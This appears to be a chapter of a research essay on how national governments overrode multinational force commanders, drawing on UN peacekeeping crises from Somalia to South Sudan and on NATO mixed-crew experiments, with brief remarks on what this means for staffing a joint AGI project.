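OIOS knew of no case in which anyone had reported a UN unit's failure to carry out a force commander's order, either to the Security Council or in the situation reports that missions routinely send to headquarters in New York. Officers in the missions reportedly preferred to keep "harmonious relations" with contingents. That motive is believable, because a force commander cannot punish a battalion that refuses his orders and may need its help the following week. Several mission leaders wanted headquarters to deal with the governments concerned, since they did not think the missions could solve the problem themselves.

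If commanders sometimes disobeyed orders to follow instructions from their capitals, and none of these cases appeared in the situation reports or reached the Council, those records must undercount refusals. The lack of recorded cases could also mean that nobody refused, but the interviews make it much more likely that refusals went unreported. The interviews do not show how many there were.

The two UN departments that ran and supported the missions disagreed. In their reply to the draft report, they wrote that challenges to command and control were "exceedingly rare" and that they dealt with them promptly by talking to member states. They also denied that they or their peacekeepers put harmony before results. If the departments did hold such talks, some cases must have reached New York by other routes, and the confidential files there may contain more than OIOS found. But officials in New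 York depend heavily on missions for news of refusals, so their impression that refusals are rare is weak evidence about those that missions don't report.

Even an honest record would miss some kinds of resistance. A contingent can agree to an order and arrive after the attackers have gone. One interviewee complained, "We are always late. Always. No exceptions." He was almost certainly exaggerating, and troops can be late because of bad roads as well as because they called home for instructions. A force commander who expects a refusal may give the task to someone else, as Hillier did in Kabul, or not give the order at all. Either way, there is no refusal to record, although the contingent's government has still limited what the force can do.

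### Other reasons for inaction

The 80 per cent of incidents without an immediate response is not a measure of disobedience, because OIOS gave several other explanations for the missions' passivity, some of which involve no conflict between a contingent and its commander.

Many missions considered themselves too weak to fight because they lacked firepower and aircraft, faced large numbers of armed men and had to cover vast areas. The missions in Darfur and South Sudan appeared to have ruled out force as unrealistic. In Congo, commanders had spread their troops over many small bases to reassure civilians, which left too few at each base to act boldly.

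Soldiers also feared punishment for using too much force. In a confidential UN survey in 2013, troops mentioned courts martial, being sent home, losing pay and prosecution by the International Criminal Court. One interviewee told OIOS, "There are penalties for action, but no penalties for inaction". This fear may be partly national, since a soldier's own country would court-martial him, but it can keep him in camp without any call from his capital.

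People also disagreed about what the mandate required. Contributing countries told OIOS that the risks to peacekeepers had grown beyond what they would accept, and some thought force was justified only in self-defence. Many peacekeepers did not understand that they had a duty to act when the host government could not or would not protect its people. During the fall of Goma, UN leaders argued that the mission could fight only in support of the Congolese army, which had fled. The mission also had a general mandate to protect civilians, but its leaders chose not to invoke it.

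In one mission, the leaders all opposed any use of force, so a contingent that stayed in its base during an attack may have been doing what its UN superiors wanted. In other missions, a UN commander who was willing to act would probably have referred such a sensitive decision upwards, which would have caused a delay within the UN's own chain of command.

OIOS's later *Inspection of the performance of missions’ operational responses to Protection of Civilians* (2018) cast some doubt on the claim that missions were simply too weak. It covered four of the five largest missions with mandates to protect civilians, from March 2014 to July 2017. The International Peace Institute reports that these missions said they had responded to 62 per cent of incidents. They were more likely to respond if they knew beforehand where the threat was, and the response rate varied with the number of people killed.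 A mission's capability and its distance from the incident had little or no relationship to its response rate.

The inspection weakens the excuse of poor resources, but it does not show that instructions from home were the real cause. If capability matters as little as the inspection found, the willingness of contingents and their governments may matter more. However, 64 per cent of the responses came after the incident, and civilian staff carried out almost a third of all responses. Distance matters less when the response is an investigation the following week than when soldiers have to stop an attack in progress. The finding on capability also conflicts with *The Accountability System for the Protection of Civilians in UN Peacekeeping* (Di Razza, 2020), which drew on an interview with a senior UN adviser on protecting civilians to report that missions usually receive enough warning but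 often lack the means to respond quickly.

The rise from 20 to 62 per cent also does not prove that missions had improved, because the later figure includes responses after the event. Only 12 per cent of the responses came before an attack. If the remaining 24 per cent came during one, missions acted before or during the violence in about 22 per cent of incidents, close to the earlier figure. This comparison is rough, because the two studies covered different missions and may have defined incidents differently.

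### The Force Intervention Brigade

In March 2013, the Security Council added the Force Intervention Brigade, with troops from South Africa, Tanzania and Malawi, to the UN mission in Congo. Resolution 2098 authorised "targeted offensive operations" against armed groups, whereas the Council had usually authorised missions to use "all necessary means". The mission publicly told M23, the rebel group that had taken Goma, to disarm or face force. M23 surrendered later that year, and other armed groups began to surrender faster.

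OIOS took this as a sign that a clear mandate matters most to a mission's readiness to use force. The wording probably helped, because a contingent could no longer say it was unsure whether the Council wanted it to attack. But the Council changed the mandate and the troops at the same time. The brigade's governments had sent their soldiers to a unit whose stated purpose was to attack armed groups, so they had less reason to object when the force commander ordered an attack. For the same reason, the brigade's success does not show how its officers would have behaved if their governments had told them to stop.

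The older brigades in the Congo mission offer a rough comparison. They served under the same force commander and already had authority to use force to protect civilians, but they mostly deployed in support of the new brigade. Many UN contingents still believed that peacekeepers should prevent violence, not enforce peace. Several contributing countries insisted on distinguishing the brigade from traditional peacekeeping. Some people in the mission called the brigade's task "a smaller mandate within a larger mandate" and complained that the UN did not expect the same use of force from every contingent. The mission's leaders adopted the slogan "One Mandate, One Mission, One Force", but doubts remained.

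Contingents therefore seem to follow orders more closely under a clear mandate if their governments have accepted it beforehand. The brigade provides little evidence that clear wording can persuade a reluctant government. It is also a single case, which OIOS evaluated only months after M23's defeat.

### Attempts to expose caveats

In its draft report, OIOS recommended that missions report to UN headquarters every failure to follow orders on protecting civilians. Headquarters would take up each case with the country concerned and regularly report the outcomes to the Security Council. The two departments objected, pointing to existing procedures such as boards of inquiry and questioning whether the Council was the right place to discuss particular failures. The final recommendation, which the departments accepted, kept the reports to headquarters but left the Secretary-General to decide whether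 to inform the Council of serious or systemic cases.

The change reduced the pressure on contributing countries. A government may be embarrassed if the Security Council hears that its battalion refused an order, but a private conversation with officials in New York is much less embarrassing.

The High-Level Independent Panel on Peace Operations, an expert group the Secretary-General had asked to review UN missions, took a stricter position in 2015. It proposed that the Secretariat decide at the outset which national caveats to accept, and that the UN treat any others as disobedience of a lawful command. This would remove the excuse for hidden caveats, but only if the UN were willing to reject contingents or send them home, which is difficult when few other countries are offering troops.

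The UN also issued more guidance and changed its training. OIOS reviewed progress on its recommendations in 2017 and found that missions' failure to respond was still a central issue. In 2018 the Secretary-General launched Action for Peacekeeping, an initiative to revive UN peacekeeping, and governments endorsed its Declaration of Shared Commitments. The initiative includes promises to improve performance and accountability, and that September the Security Council adopted a resolution on both.

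Di Razza found in 2020 that the UN's sanctions for poor performance in protecting civilians were inconsistent, opaque and highly politicised. Many investigations into failures to protect civilians remained confidential, so outsiders often could not tell whether anyone had acted on them. She recommended that the UN consider a country's record on protecting civilians when it selects contingents. That would give governments that value their place in UN missions a reason to let their troops act.

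Hidden caveats were still a concern in 2021, when the UN Secretariat's *Uniformed Capability Requirements for UN Peacekeeping* included an aim to "remove or pre-disclose all operational caveats". UN guidelines issued in 2023 added a form for reporting caveats. The form makes reporting easier and could produce records that researchers can compare, but it gives a government no new reason to disclose a restriction it wants to hide, or an officer any new reason to report a contingent whose cooperation he needs. Like the reporting duty in the 2019 policy, it also misses soft caveats.

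As of 2026, there is little evidence that these measures have changed how contingents behave. The UN does not appear to publish a regular count of refused orders or declared caveats, so outsiders cannot tell whether either has become more or less common. A rise in reports could reflect more disobedience or more honest reporting by missions.

The available figures track whether recommendations were implemented. OIOS's online record of its 2018 inspection lists five critical and four important recommendations and shows none as implemented, but the count is undated and may be out of date. OIOS's *Recommendation implementation rate for reports issued from January 2015 to June 2026* (2026) covers newer evaluations. A June 2025 evaluation of how the mission in South Sudan protected civilians made five recommendations, and the mission had implemented none by mid-2026. Of four recommendations on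 children and armed conflict from the same month, UN bodies had implemented one and declined another. This is slow progress for recommendations that are supposed to be mandatory, though some may need more than a year. A mission can also carry out a recommendation on paper without changing how its contingents respond to orders from home.

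## What contingents did when a crisis came

The UN's evaluators did not name any country or describe a specific order that a government had overruled. Accounts of individual crises often include both details, because a government that disagrees with a force commander tends to defend itself in public. For five disputes between 1993 and 2016, there is enough testimony to establish who gave the order, who declined to carry it out and, in most cases, what the government at home said about it.

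### Mogadishu, 1993

In May 1993 the UN took over from an American-led force in Somalia, which had suffered civil war and famine. A Turkish general, Cevik Bir, commanded the UN force, and a retired American admiral, Jonathan Howe, headed the mission. On 5 June gunmen in the capital, Mogadishu, ambushed Pakistani peacekeepers and killed more than 20 of them.

Bir ordered a Saudi and a Kuwaiti contingent to help the Pakistanis, but neither moved. Pringle (1993), in *Mutiny simmers under the blue helmet*, could not establish whether they lacked time to consult their capitals or did not want to go. UN officials kept quiet about the episode and Pakistan did not complain, so it might easily have gone unrecorded.

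The dispute with Italy was much more public. Italy had about 2,400 soldiers in Somalia under General Bruno Loi, and about 800 of them held the north of the city. The UN blamed the ambush on a warlord, Mohamed Farah Aideed, and Howe ordered his arrest. Italy, the former colonial ruler of southern Somalia, preferred to negotiate. In early July Italian soldiers died in the fighting for the first time since the UN had taken command. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that Italy's defence minister, Fabio Fabbri, demanded a larger role for Loi in planning operations and said that Italy would otherwise "have to reconsider the situation".

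On 12 July American helicopters attacked a building that the UN believed to be Aideed's command centre. More than 50 Somalis died, according to the Red Cross. Italy called for a halt to combat operations until the UN had reviewed the mission's goals. Two days later Kofi Annan, who then ran UN peacekeeping, announced that the UN had asked Italy to remove Loi for not following orders. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *UN in Somalia Caught In a Debate Over Force vs. Diplomacy*, Loi had refused to obey UN orders until he cleared them with Rome.

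The Italian government did not deny that its general answered to Rome. Clough (1993), in *Rome says commander will stay*, quoted Fabbri telling parliament that the general had "acted on his original instructions from Rome". Fabbri added that the choice of the contingent's commander was a matter of Italian sovereignty. Ministers seldom back an officer accused of insubordination by the UN so openly, which makes Mogadishu one of the best-documented cases of a dual line of command.

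UN officials were not sure they had the right to dismiss Loi, and a spokesman told The Independent that the question was under discussion. Talks in Mogadishu calmed the row, and he kept his post until his tour ended in September. In August he announced that his troops would leave the capital for the countryside, which he called "the only way we can show we don't agree" with UN policy. The UN had itself demanded in July that the Italians leave Mogadishu (Clough, 1993, *UN dismisses Italian general in Somalia*), so each side could present the move as its own idea.

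American officers told the Los Angeles Times (*Italy to Move Troops Out of Somali Capital*, 1993) that several contingents suspected the Italians of favouring Aideed. There were unconfirmed reports that Italian officials had warned him of UN raids. Fabbri denied any connivance. His government said the Italians had recovered a post called Checkpoint Pasta by talking to elders in Aideed's area, without firing a shot.

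Fabbri also claimed that the Italians had twice offered to capture Aideed and that the UN command had told them not to, once because it had no order for his arrest. Clough's *UN 'twice told Italians not to arrest Aideed'* gives only the minister's side, and its dates are muddled. If Fabbri was right, Italy objected more to how the UN pursued Aideed than to the aim of catching him.

Other governments besides Italy's also intervened. Annan said that four or five of the 27 contributing countries (15 to 19 per cent) had at first refused certain tasks until their capitals approved them, and that most of these cases had since been resolved. Few figures of this kind include the total number of contributors, although Annan had reason to play the problem down. Dixon, an American naval officer, concluded in the thesis *United Nations Operation in Somalia II* that the UN never achieved unity of effort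 in Somalia.

Italian doubts about the hunt for Aideed turned out to be reasonable. In October 1993 an American raid on his lieutenants ended in a battle that killed 18 American soldiers, and President Clinton soon announced that American troops would leave. A UN commission of inquiry later called the mandate "too pretentious" for the means and the will available to carry it out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Red-Faced United Nations Keeps Lid on Somalia Report*. Still, as one UN official told Pringle, "you can't have someone operating differently". A commander may need contributors to obey even when their objections are sound, because he cannot run an operation if one district follows a different strategy.

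### Pristina airport, 1999

In June 1999 NATO's air war against Yugoslavia ended and a NATO-led force under a British general, Mike Jackson, moved into Kosovo. About 200 Russian soldiers from the NATO-led peacekeeping force in neighbouring Bosnia drove through Serbia and reached the airport at Pristina, Kosovo's capital, before Jackson's troops. The American general Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander in Europe and Jackson's superior, feared Russia would fly in reinforcements.

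According to a *Newsweek* report quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (1999), Clark ordered an airborne assault to take the airfield, and Jackson refused to carry it out. Clark then asked Admiral James Ellis, the American head of NATO's southern command, to land helicopters on the runways to stop Russian transport planes from using them. Ellis also refused. In The Independent's wording, Jackson apparently told Clark, "I'm not going to start the Third World War for you."

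Accounts differ on how far this was one man's decision. In the *Newsweek* version, Jackson refused, and Ellis balked because he thought Jackson would not like the plan. But The Spectator (1999) wrote that Jackson "did not exactly refuse" but made clear to Clark that the French, American and finally British commanders were playing their red cards. It also reported that Ellis supported Jackson and referred Clark's request to Washington. The most senior American officer, Hugh Shelton, then spoke to his British counterpart, Charles Guthrie, and the plan went no further. The Irish Times' *`Clash of the generals' hints at US, British tensions* reported that the British government admitted only to "discussions" between the two generals.

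In all the accounts, Clark did not get the backing he needed. He outranked Jackson, but the British government kept full command of its troops. The US government did not support him either, although he was an American general. Like Hillier in Kabul, he could not count on his own country's forces.

Clark's fear was reasonable, because a reinforced Russian garrison might have claimed part of Kosovo. But the reinforcements did not come, partly because Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria denied Russia use of their airspace. Within a week Russia and the United States had agreed on terms for Russian troops to join the NATO-led force. The refusal therefore did NATO little harm, though Jackson could not have known that when he argued with Clark.

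Nobody can tell whether an assault would have led to shooting between NATO and Russian soldiers. Adrian Freer, the British brigadier whose paratroopers went to the airfield, told Prishtina Insight 25 years later that the 24 hours beside the Russians were "weird" and that a "disaster" had been averted. He was hardly neutral, but attacking the troops of a nuclear power carried a risk out of proportion to the airfield's value, and a refusal backed from home removed that risk. Governments' power to hold back their troops left the Norwegians at Maymana waiting for relief, but it can also stop a commander from doing something reckless. Whether it helps depends on how well the governments judge the order.

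### Sierra Leone, 2000

A peace accord of July 1999 was meant to end eight years of civil war in Sierra Leone. The UN sent a force to help disarm the fighters, including those of the main rebel group, the Revolutionary United Front (RUF), led by Foday Sankoh. Nigeria had supplied most of an earlier West African force and wanted to command the new one. Western countries including Britain and the United States objected because of Nigeria's patchy record, and command went to an Indian general, Vijay Jetley. The head of mission and Jetley's deputy were both Nigerian.

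In May 2000 the RUF attacked the UN force, killing at least ten peacekeepers and capturing some 500, according to Human Rights Watch. During the mission's troubles, Jetley ordered Nigerian troops to the front-line town of Masiaka, and they refused to go. According to the BBC's *Nigeria* (2000), an Indian officer made this allegation anonymously and a senior Nigerian officer confirmed it. The Nigerian officer defended the refusal by saying that the Indians were leaving all the dangerous jobs to his men. The two sides disputed nearly everything else, so their agreement here is strong evidence that the refusal happened. Neither officer told the BBC whether the Nigerian government had ordered the troops to refuse.

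A leaked memorandum attributed to Jetley made far graver charges. It claimed that the head of mission and the deputy force commander acted on instructions from Nigeria, even if this harmed the peace process, and that they built ties with Sankoh behind Jetley's back. It claimed that the deputy had "probably" betrayed some of Jetley's operational plans to Sankoh. It also accused senior Nigerian officers of profiting from illegal diamond mining with the rebels' connivance. The text, which appears on The Sierra Leone Web's *Report on the Crisis in Sierra Leone*, is written in the first person, but Jetley told the BBC that he could not recall writing it.

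Much of the memorandum's evidence is weak. It infers collusion from the timing of the attacks, from intercepted rebel messages that it does not quote, and from the fact that the rebels first attacked Kenyans and Indians. It also relies on what people in the capital, Freetown, "popularly believed", which was that a Nigerian battalion commander drove Sankoh to safety when a crowd stormed Sankoh's house on 8 May. It adds that the commander reportedly then kept Sankoh at his own home.

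The UN Security Council's *Fourth report of the Secretary-General on the United Nations Mission* (2000) gives a different account, in which Sankoh vanished in the confusion with some of his bodyguards, and former Sierra Leonean soldiers caught him on 17 May as he returned to the house. The head of the mission accused in the memorandum would normally have supplied the information for such a report, so the two accounts do not settle what happened.

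Nigeria's army chief, Victor Malu, denied that his officers had smuggled diamonds and said Jetley was making excuses for his own incompetence. He demanded Jetley's dismissal and said, "We are not going to serve under that man in whatever circumstances". Whether or not the memorandum was accurate, Nigeria's army chief had publicly rejected the UN force commander's authority over Nigerian troops.

The memorandum also gives reasons for failure other than orders from national governments. Its author says he could not speak directly to any battalion commander, and that some companies had only one radio. He had 20 UN trucks, half of which had gone to a private contractor. He cancelled troop movements for lack of fuel, and posts surrounded by rebels ran out of food and water. Soldiers from several countries handed over their weapons at the slightest danger because, in his view, nobody at home had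 prepared them to fight. The commander of the Ghanaian battalion failed to carry out an order to patrol towards the diamond town of Koidu, but the author does not blame the Ghanaian government.

Britain sent troops who stayed outside the UN command. The Secretary-General said they had gone "for national reasons" but credited them with helping to restore calm in Freetown and with securing the airport at Lungi. According to an article on the Global Policy Forum website, British officials wanted the RUF defeated, while the UN hoped to bring it back into a peace process.

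By October India was withdrawing its contingent, which the UN Security Council's *Report of the Security Council mission to Sierra Leone* (2000) called a serious loss. The report also found that contingents understood the mandate differently, and attributed this partly to national views and partly to the mandate's vague wording. Annan, by then Secretary-General, acknowledged "a serious lack of cohesion within the Mission".

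Of the five disputes, this one comes closest to a national split, because the force's leaders divided into Indian and Nigerian sides. The quarrel ended when the force commander's country withdrew its soldiers, with neither side in control of the force. The UN found other troops, appointed a Kenyan commander and finished disarming the rebels in early 2002.

### The Golan Heights, 2014

A small UN force has patrolled a buffer zone between Israel and Syria on the Golan Heights since 1974. In late August 2014 Syrian rebels, probably from the Nusra Front, a group linked to al-Qaeda, captured 45 Fijian peacekeepers and surrounded more than 70 Filipinos at two other posts. The force commander, the Indian general Iqbal Singh Singha, was trying to free the Fijians without a battle.

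The Philippine military chief, Gregorio Pio Catapang, said Singha had told the 40 Filipinos in one camp to surrender their weapons. Catapang advised them not to, according to the Associated Press' *Filipino force defied UN commander in Golan crisis*. The Philippine Daily Inquirer's *PH peacekeepers defied UN order to surrender* reported that their local commander, Captain Nilo Ramones, cleared his decision to disobey with defence and military officials. The Filipinos fought the rebels for seven hours and then slipped out of the camp.

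Hervé Ladsous, the head of UN peacekeeping, described the order differently. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *UN chief denies giving order for peacekeepers to surrender to militants*, he said the Filipinos were told "not to shoot" and never to hand over their weapons. Catapang replied that he had demanded the order in writing because he expected a denial. The Philippine Daily Inquirer's *Filipino peacekeepers’ defiance of order to surrender recalled* reports that Catapang relied on Colonel Ezra Enriquez for his report to the Philippine president. Enriquez had himself defied Singha, so he had an interest in showing that the order was outrageous, just as Ladsous had an interest in showing that it was acceptable.

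The Filipinos seem to have disobeyed by either account, because they fought a long battle after an order that at least told them to hold their fire. Catapang argued that the order was improper. "He is ordering something that we feel is not authorized", he said of Singha in The Philippine Star's *AFP insists Filipino peacekeepers ordered to surrender* (2014). His complaint resembles the ground for appeal in the Beauvais agreement, but the governments in that case had agreed on a procedure beforehand, while the Filipinos decided the question with rebels outside the camp.

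Enriquez commanded the Philippine contingent and was also Singha's chief of staff, so the refusal involved a senior officer in the force commander's own headquarters. According to Rappler, he wrote on Facebook that he had never before defied an order in 30 years of service. He offered to resign, and Singha put him on leave.

Singha called the escape "an act of cowardice" and accused the Filipinos of endangering the Fijian hostages. The rebels released the Fijians unharmed about two weeks later, though that does not prove he was wrong to worry. The Filipinos put their own safety first and left the Fijians at risk. As far as public accounts show, neither the Filipino troops nor their government had consulted Fiji about that risk.

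### Juba, 2016

The inquiry into the UN force in Juba, the capital of South Sudan, shows how troops' inaction can appear to result from national decisions when the evidence points largely to other causes. In July 2016 fighting broke out in Juba between soldiers loyal to President Salva Kiir and those of his rival, Riek Machar. The UN mission had more than 1,800 infantry at its main compound, UN House, in contingents from China, Ethiopia, Nepal and India. Tens of thousands of displaced people lived in camps beside the compound.

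On 11 July government soldiers broke into the Terrain compound, a residence for foreign aid workers about a kilometre from UN House. They killed a South Sudanese journalist and raped several aid workers. People inside repeatedly called the UN for help during the attack, but no peacekeepers came. South Sudanese security forces took most of the residents out that evening, and a private security firm collected the last few the next morning.

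The Secretary-General asked Patrick Cammaert, a retired Dutch general with long experience of UN command, to lead an independent investigation, and the UN published a summary of his findings that November. Cammaert found that when the mission asked for a force to go to Terrain, every contingent refused, saying its troops were fully committed. He also found that Chinese soldiers had abandoned some of their defensive positions at one of the camps at least twice. Two Chinese peacekeepers had died after a projectile hit their vehicle on 10 July.

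Cammaert blamed poor leadership above all. The force did not operate under a unified command, and the four contingents received several, sometimes conflicting, orders. The commander of the Chinese battalion had to direct all the troops at UN House while also leading his own. The published findings focus more on weak preparation and aversion to risk than on instructions from capitals. Governments may have told their officers to stay in camp, as OIOS found some had elsewhere, but frightened officers with contradictory orders could also have decided to stay there on their own.

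China's defence ministry had already rejected claims that its peacekeepers deserted their posts. Kenya's government reacted most strongly, after the inquiry led the Secretary-General to dismiss the force commander, the Kenyan general Johnson Ondieki, who had been in the post for only a few weeks when the fighting began. Kenya said the UN had made him a scapegoat and announced that it would withdraw its contingent of about 1,000 soldiers, which was not among the four at UN House. It agreed to return in 2017 after talks with a new Secretary-General.

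The UN could dismiss Ondieki because he was its own force commander in Juba. It had no such power over Loi, who led Italy's contingent in Mogadishu and was in the Italian chain of command. But the UN still lost troops by dismissing Ondieki, so a Secretary-General who wants to punish a failure has to consider how the officer's government may retaliate.

Written restrictions explain more of the inaction in Kosovo in March 2004. Albanian crowds attacked Serbs and other minorities for two days, and 19 people died. In Prizren, a town in the German sector, German soldiers largely stayed in their bases while the crowds burned Serb houses and churches. Germany's rules barred its troops from using tear gas, so they had few options between standing by and shooting. The commander of the whole force was also German but was still bound by those rules. However, the riots spread to many places at once and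 surprised everyone, so better rules might not have protected Prizren.

### Contingents that left, and one that stayed

Some governments have taken their troops home in protest. In 1960 and 1961, a political struggle in the Congo divided the countries that had contributed to a large UN force. Several, including Egypt (then part of the United Arab Republic), Guinea, Morocco and Indonesia, thought the UN had failed to support the elected prime minister, Patrice Lumumba, whose rivals overthrew, imprisoned and eventually killed him. They withdrew their contingents, and the force shrank from about 20,000 soldiers to fewer than 15,000. The mission continued because other countries stayed and India sent a brigade.

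The UN force in Sinai had stood between Egypt and Israel for a decade when Egypt asked for its removal in May 1967. India and Yugoslavia, which supplied nearly half of the roughly 3,400 soldiers, made clear that they would respect Egypt's wish. The Secretary-General, U Thant, who also believed that the UN had no right to stay without Egypt's consent, agreed to withdraw the whole force. Even if he had thought otherwise, he could hardly have kept an effective force there without the two governments' support. War broke out on 5 June, before all the troops had left.

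On 7 April 1994, at the start of the genocide in Rwanda, Rwandan soldiers killed ten Belgian peacekeepers who had been protecting the prime minister. Belgium decided to withdraw its contingent, the best equipped in the UN force, and urged other governments to end the mission. On 11 April Belgian troops left a school in the capital, Kigali, where about 2,000 people had taken refuge with them. Militias and soldiers killed most of those people soon afterwards.

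The Security Council cut the force to 270, but the Canadian force commander, Roméo Dallaire, kept about 450 soldiers, most of them Ghanaians. His Ghanaian deputy, Henry Anyidoho, told him that Ghana's troops would stay, and Ghana's government supported the decision. The remaining soldiers helped protect thousands of people in Kigali. The Ghanaians were less well equipped than the Belgians, so equipment alone cannot explain who stayed.

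Rwanda is still an imperfect comparison, because hostile broadcasts had singled out the Belgians and Belgium had just lost ten men. It also doesn't show what the Ghanaians would have done if their government had recalled them, because by staying they obeyed both the force commander and their own government. Their conduct shows that a contingent may stay in extreme danger when its officers and government both want it to.

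### Five kinds of outcome

The table below sorts these crises by what contingents did. Some crises appear more than once because different contingents behaved differently, or because a refusal led to a withdrawal.

| Outcome | Where it occurred | Role of the home government |
|---|---|---|
| Inaction | Saudi and Kuwaiti troops in Mogadishu; German troops in Kosovo in 2004; four contingents in Juba | Clear in the German rules of 2004; unproven in Mogadishu and Juba |
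| Refusal of an order | Italians in Mogadishu; Jackson at Pristina; Nigerians in Sierra Leone; Filipinos on the Golan | Well supported except in Sierra Leone, where nobody has shown that Nigeria ordered the refusal at Masiaka |
| Withdrawal | Several countries in the Congo; India and Yugoslavia in Sinai; Belgium in Rwanda; India in Sierra Leone; Kenya after Juba | Clear, because only a government can take its contingent out of a force |
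| Separate dealings with a local party | Italians with Somali elders; alleged Nigerian dealings with the RUF | Italy acknowledged its talks but denied connivance; Nigeria denied smuggling diamonds |
| Seizure of the force or its common assets | No case found | None |

The strongest evidence that officers put their own governments before the force commander comes from refusals those governments openly supported, as Italy, Britain and the Philippines did. Inaction is much weaker evidence, because fear, lack of fuel or confused orders can also keep soldiers in camp. Several of these causes were present at once in Sierra Leone and Juba, and nobody has separated their effects.

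Contingents also disobey less often than the list suggests. Journalists and investigators looked into these nine crises because something went wrong, and nobody has counted the crises in which contingents carried out dangerous orders without complaint. Annan's estimate for Somalia suggests that most contributors there did not openly insist on clearing orders at home, even in a mission famous for such disputes. The nine cases therefore illustrate what can happen when a government and a force commander disagree, but they can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

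None of the nine crises ended with a contingent taking over its own force, the force's headquarters or its shared equipment. Even the memorandum from Sierra Leone, which accuses the Nigerians of undermining Jetley from within and trying to discredit him, does not accuse them of taking his headquarters by force. These cases are only modest evidence that such seizures are rare, because they are famous for disputes over orders and did not come from a systematic search for seizures. Contingents may also have had little reason to try, since they brought most of their own weapons and vehicles, and a government that disliked the mission could order its troops home.

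The Russian dash to Pristina came nearest to a seizure of common assets. Russian soldiers left one NATO-led force on their own country's orders and occupied an airport that another NATO-led force was about to use. This was not strictly a seizure of common assets, because the airport did not belong to the force they had left. The soldiers did not need help from another contingent to take the airport, but they could not bring in reinforcements because other countries refused to let Russian planes fly over them.

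## Mixed crews and international staffs

Nearly all the troops in these crises served in national contingents, which could stay in camp or go home as complete units. Researchers in a joint AGI project would more likely work in mixed units, meaning crews or teams in which people from several countries work side by side. A mixed team has no national commander or separate camp, so it may lack the divisions along which multinational forces tend to split.

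### The Claude V. Ricketts

In the early 1960s the United States proposed a Multilateral Force, a fleet of nuclear-armed ships that several NATO countries would own and run together. The plan called for 25 ships resembling merchant vessels, each with eight Polaris ballistic missiles. It would give the allies, above all West Germany, a part in nuclear defence without helping any of them build its own nuclear weapons. American planners wanted mixed crews partly because a wholly German or Italian crew could sail home with the missiles if its government ordered it to, whereas a mixed crew could do so only if sailors from several countries agreed.

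Governments, rather than the sailors, would have decided when to fire. Under the American proposals, a launch would have needed the consent of the United States and of other participating governments. Later ideas for locks on model weights resemble this rule. The negotiators never settled how many of the other governments would have to agree. Nobody built the ships, so no crew practised the procedure.

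For 18 months from mid-1964, the US Navy tested mixed crewing on a guided-missile destroyer, the Claude V. Ricketts, with sailors from six allied countries serving alongside Americans. According to Priest's *'In Common Cause'* (2005), the trial was meant to show that mixed crews were viable for the proposed fleet. The table shows the crew's make-up, based on figures in the caption of a Wikimedia Commons photograph, *NATO sailors on USS Claude V. Ricketts (DDG-5) in 1965*, and each country's share calculated from them.

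| Country | Officers | Enlisted sailors | Share of crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 10 | 164 | 53% |
| West Germany | 2 | 40 | 13% |
| Italy | 2 | 30 | 10% |
| Greece | 2 | 24 | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 24 | 8% |
| Netherlands | 1 | 17 | 5% |
| Turkey | 1 | 10 | 3% |

The Big Nickel's *Mixed Manning Demonstration Was a Success*, a reprinted magazine article, gives the same American numbers. It also reports a policy that no nation should provide more than 40 per cent of any department. Americans made up 53 per cent of the crew, so at least one department must have exceeded that limit. The limit may have applied only to the allied navies, or to the planned fleet. Either way, the United States supplied more than half the crew, the captain and his deputy, and its navy owned the ship.

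Sailors bunked with their work division rather than their countrymen, and everyone used English. Stars and Stripes (1964) reported that this sometimes put men of seven nations in one living compartment. A typical bridge watch had an Italian officer in charge, a Dutch junior officer, a German at the helm and a British boatswain's mate. The allied sailors had trained at home and at US Navy schools, and they spent several weeks working alongside the Americans they were replacing.

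The sailors' home navies still kept some control over them. The men were paid in dollars, but at rates their home countries set. Some got a few extra cents a day in place of their usual alcohol allowance, since US Navy ships were dry. When a sailor broke the rules, the captain and the senior officer on board from the sailor's country handled the case together.

The US Navy judged the trial a success. When the ship returned in July 1965 from five months in the Mediterranean, its captain, Thomas Fortson, said he was "even more convinced" that mixed crews were militarily feasible, but he gave no details, according to a news report in the Papers Past archive. Paul Nitze, the Secretary of the Navy, later declared that the trial had "singularly achieved" its objective. Both men served the navy that ran the trial, so their praise is weak evidence of what difficulties arose. But the ship completed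 a long deployment and called at ports in five European countries, which would have been hard for a crew that could not work together.

The trial tested whether men from seven countries could live together and run a complex ship, but not what they would do if their governments disagreed about where the ship should go or whom it should fight. Greeks and Turks served aboard while their governments were in a bitter dispute over Cyprus, and the published accounts mention no trouble between them. That is mildly encouraging, but neither government had any reason to involve the ship in the dispute.

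There may have been one small recall, by Turkey. It decided in January 1965 not to join the Multilateral Force, and the July 1965 report leaves the Turks out of its list of nationalities on board. However, the photograph caption implies that the Turkish sailors stayed until December. If they did leave early, the ship managed easily without them, because there were only 11.

The plan failed for political reasons. France opposed it, and Britain proposed an alternative in late 1964 that relied more on nationally crewed forces. The Soviet Union objected to giving West Germany any share in nuclear weapons, which complicated talks on a nonproliferation treaty. In December 1964 President Lyndon Johnson stopped pressing the allies to join, and the plan faded over the next two years. The Ricketts experience could not settle the harder question of which governments would control the missiles.

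### Germans on NATO's radar aircraft

NATO later built a permanent mixed unit for its Airborne Warning and Control System (AWACS), whose radar aircraft can detect planes about 400 kilometres away and direct fighters towards them. The fleet is based at Geilenkirchen in western Germany and is one of the few assets that NATO itself owns and operates. Germans make up about a third of the unit's personnel, according to the Bundestag's *Final Report by the Commission* (2015), which reviewed the German parliament's rights over military deployments. Each government still keeps full command of its own soldiers in the aircrews.

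This arrangement caused a dispute in 2003. As the United States prepared to invade Iraq, NATO sent AWACS aircraft to watch the airspace of neighbouring Turkey. Between 26 February and 17 April they flew 105 missions, all with Germans on board. Chancellor Gerhard Schröder called the flights routine and did not ask the Bundestag to approve them. His government said several times that it would withdraw its soldiers from the aircraft if Turkey entered the war. The other countries therefore knew that a third of the crew might leave just as the mission became dangerous.

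The opposition Free Democrats lost a Bundestag vote on the matter by 303 to 274 and took the government to court. In its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 7 May 2008*, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the government had violated the Bundestag's rights. It held that parliament must approve a deployment if there is a concrete expectation that German soldiers will become involved in armed conflict. That expectation must rest on tangible evidence, such as the mission's purpose or its crews' powers, and the involvement must be close at hand. The aircraft over Turkey carried no weapons, but they could direct fighters, and from 20 March NATO's rules allowed attacks on planes with recognisably hostile intent.

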